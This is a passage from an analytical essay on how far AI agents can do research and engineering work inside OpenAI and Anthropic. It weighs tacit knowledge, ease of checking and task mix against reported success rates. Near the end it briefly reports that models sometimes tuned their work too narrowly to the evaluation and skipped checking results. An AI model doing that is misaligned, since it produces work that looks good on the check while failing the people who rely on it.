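| KernelGen 1P | A correct program that runs faster | "Strong" for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Internal debugging | The cause of a bug, or a fix | 50.5% for GPT-5.5 |
| OpenAI-Proof Q&A | An explanation of the cause | 5.8% for the best of three models |

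All four tests use code or hardware that belongs to OpenAI, yet the results range from almost nothing to almost full marks. GPT-5.5 took three of the four, so differences between models can't account for this range. The grading explains part of it, because when OpenAI analysed the debugging results by length of task, it gave credit for any help that would have let the researcher continue, including a partial explanation. OpenAI may also have trained its models on the repository behind Monorepo-Bench, in which case the private code was not new to them. Still, since a model can do so well on one of these tests, a lack of public text about OpenAI can't be the main reason for its low score on another.

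### Fewer questions for colleagues

Local know-how should matter most for quick questions, such as when a researcher's job won't start and she asks in a support channel which setting to change. OpenAI-Proof Q&A has no problems like this, but OpenAI's September 2026 report *Research acceleration* contains some evidence about them. Researchers were posting fewer new questions in one of the main internal channels for technical help, and as far as OpenAI knows, they had not moved to another channel run by people. Several teams that held office hours for researchers with broken experiments noticed attendance falling, and one team stopped holding them. Staff also said that agents were excellent at troubleshooting the company's research systems.

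This evidence is indirect. The systems may have become easier to use, or agents may now write so much of the code that researchers run into different problems. Some researchers may be accepting wrong answers from an agent without realizing that a colleague would have given a better one. But each researcher was running more experiments than before, which should have produced more questions, and agents were most likely answering many of them. If so, much of the know-how that people used to get by asking was already in OpenAI's code, logs and documents, or an agent could find it by trying things, which would make most of it relational in Collins's terms.

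In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, one employee describes a similar change at the company with regret. Work used to run on small favours, such as helping a colleague get a script running, and each favour made people a little more aware of one another. Claude is faster, and nobody owes it a favour in return. Such favours are also one way people pick up tacit knowledge, as the laser builders did on their visits. If researchers stop asking each other for help, they may learn less about how their colleagues think. But questions typed to an agent leave a record, unlike most questions asked across a desk, so the company may end up with more of its know-how in writing.

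Agents needed more help with longer work. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Some interventions presumably supplied a fact about OpenAI's systems that the agent couldn't have found. In others, the researcher may have corrected a careless mistake or changed her mind about what she wanted. The published figures don't separate these cases. Sorting the interventions by content would give a fairly direct measure of the know-how that agents lack, because each one is something a person had to add for the work to succeed.

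### What changed between March and October

In November, OpenAI published a second *Research acceleration* report, "The jagged frontier", which estimates how often agents finish a task without anyone stepping in. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. The remaining 54% of the shorter tasks presumably include some that an agent finished after a researcher corrected it.

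OpenAI's researchers also changed what they asked agents to do, so better models may be responsible for only part of the rise. The November figures for October show how much this could matter. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor training runs but only 25% of requests to write inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, draws the same contrast. Suppose that these were the only two kinds of work and that agents never got any better at either. If monitoring grew from 10% of requests to 40%, the overall success rate would rise from

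0.10 × 79% + 0.90 × 25% = 30.4%

to

0.40 × 79% + 0.60 × 25% = 46.6%.

The September report suggests a shift in this direction. In January, agents at OpenAI mostly wrote code for research and infrastructure. By August they were doing more of everything, especially technical help and monitoring runs. Researchers were also delegating longer and more ambitious tasks, which would lower the overall success rate, though the effect should be smaller when OpenAI compares tasks of similar length. The change in the mix of tasks probably accounts for some of the rise in success, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

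Part of the rise may therefore reflect know-how that people gained. A researcher who has worked with agents for six months has a sense of which jobs to hand over and how much to explain, though she may find it hard to put into words. That experience helps her get better results from a model even if the model itself hasn't changed.

The gap between 79% and 25% is hard to explain with the frozen-model argument. Reading a training run is one of the best examples of a skill that experts struggle to describe, while several complete programs for serving models are public, and one might expect an agent to have learned a lot from them. The labels may be misleading, though. A researcher who asks an agent to watch a run overnight may only want to know whether it has crashed or the loss has jumped, and on most nights neither happens. An agent could do this well and still be unable to interpret Marin's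 loss spikes, which experienced people disagreed about. Inference code at OpenAI probably has to suit private models and hardware, and to improve on a version that specialists have already tuned.

### A crash and a debugging flag

Claude could not have learned from any public text which debugging flag was crashing Anthropic's training jobs, but it found the flag in about two hours by testing one setting at a time. It also made sure it could reproduce the crash reliably before confirming a fix.

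This problem suited trial and error because it was clear after each attempt whether the job still crashed. Many of the problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A had subtler symptoms. If a training measurement looks slightly wrong but the job keeps running, it may be impossible to confirm a guess about the cause without repeating much of the run. Local know-how is worth more in that situation, because someone who remembers a similar case can go straight to the likely cause. Claude didn't need such a memory for the crash because it could test each guess so easily.

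Anthropic chose this case as an example, so it can't show how often Claude succeeds. The company's wider figures are mixed. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, about 50 points higher than six months earlier, as judged by another Claude. Anthropic also found that an automatic Claude review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its chat service, claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had missed all the bugs behind those incidents, despite their local know-how.

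People inside a company don't share all of its know-how, and a large codebase can be unfamiliar to almost everyone who works on it. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says it would have taken so long because fixing other people's bugs requires holding a lot of unfamiliar code in mind at once. For this kind of work, an agent that reads quickly may be better suited than an insider who knows one part of the system well.

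### Supplying what pretraining missed

A company can let an agent search its code, documents and messages. This is enough when the fact the agent lacks is recorded there and the agent can tell that it matters. The company can also train the model on private material before freezing the model's weights.

The simplest way to teach a model a company's private know-how would be to continue pretraining on internal code, logs and discussions. The model could then learn conventions that no single document states, much as GPT-3.5 inferred the location of City 50337 from thousands of distances. Reinforcement learning on tasks from the company's history would teach it more. OpenAI uses the hidden tests in Monorepo-Bench to score models, but a developer could use the same results as a reward in training. Old bugs would also make suitable tasks, because the company knows what caused them. Since this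 training rewards whatever works, a model could even learn some of the company's unrecognised knowledge.

When experts set the tasks, they decide what counts as a good answer. An expert might describe a failing run and list the points a sound diagnosis should cover. A model can learn some judgement this way even where no program could score the answer, but only judgement that the expert is aware of or can recognise when she sees it. The model may also learn her mistakes, as with the safety researchers' scores in TASTE.

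There is little public evidence of how much companies train models on their private know-how. The system cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 both list information that "human trainers and researchers provide or generate" as a source of training data. So OpenAI does train on material from researchers, and some of it may be tasks in their own fields. The phrase is too general to show that the company trains models on its private repositories or on records of its failed experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn doubted that developers were yet training directly for the skill that TasteVal measures. OpenAI and Anthropic clearly have such repositories and records, and it would be surprising if neither had tried to train on them, but that is a guess.

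A company might hesitate to train a model on its private code because the model might reveal that code to customers, so the company might have to keep that version for its own staff. The training would also go out of date. OpenAI notes that the tools and systems its researchers rely on are changing rapidly, and a model trained in the spring would miss any conventions adopted later. Private training can reduce how much an agent has to find out on the job, but the company would need to repeat it often or combine it with good records.

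### Whether success depends on what is written down

OpenAI's results don't closely fit the idea that missing text is the main obstacle for agents. If it were, agents should do well at work that public text covers and badly at work that it doesn't. PostTrainBench Lite, a test in the GPT-5.6 card, gives an agent five hours and one GPU to improve a small public model on a public benchmark. One of the models is SmolLM3, whose training Hugging Face has described in detail. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 but often fell back on a narrow set of strategies and could not reliably carry out a full training recipe across different models and goals. The same model performed strongly on OpenAI's private hardware.

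The comparison is imperfect because the leading companies keep much of their know-how in this area secret. But OpenAI describes one fault that has little to do with secrecy. When models reasoned for longer, they sometimes tuned their work too narrowly to the evaluation, which made the results worse. Introductory machine-learning courses warn against this, so the advice was almost certainly in the models' training data, but they didn't follow it. The agents in RECLAIM that failed to check their work against a paper's numbers had the same weakness.

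How easily an agent can check its work fits the evidence better. An agent can quickly test whether a program for a chip gives the right output and measure how fast it runs. Anthropic's crash and training-speed test were just as easy to check. Models did worst at explaining why a large run went slightly wrong, and such explanations are much harder to check. This would also explain why private knowledge matters so little in some cases, since an agent that can check its work quickly can make up for what it doesn't know with a few dozen attempts.

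Ease of checking doesn't explain everything. Programmers can test inference code, yet agents succeeded at only a quarter of those requests. PostTrainBench Lite gives the agent a score to aim at, but training takes up much of the five hours, leaving time for only a few tries. Task length matters too, since success fell on longer tasks in both the debugging test and OpenAI's records of daily work. Length and ease of checking are hard to separate, because a problem may take people a long time when they have no quick way to test a guess.

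How companies collect these figures also limits what anyone can conclude from them. OpenAI's success rates in the September report leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so they mainly describe work that is easy to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough outside study of a leading company, has the same limit. It followed 11 weeks of work with internal data and interviews, and found that Anthropic's models were improving at about 1.9 times the historical rate on clearly defined tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and warns that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

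Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The redacted material had already been written down, so this part of Anthropic's know-how can be put into words, even though it is secret.

It is hardest to check how well agents would do the work that OpenAI's researchers have kept for themselves. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced at OpenAI up to August. That could mean that agents plan badly, or that researchers prefer to do the planning and haven't asked agents to do it. The people interviewed for the November report did complain about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". When asked about certain ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, they credited humans with them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed within months, they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent,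 had helped to produce key insights about pretraining. Pretraining is among the most secret subjects in the field and the most expensive to experiment on, and Codex was working alongside people who knew OpenAI's earlier runs. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.
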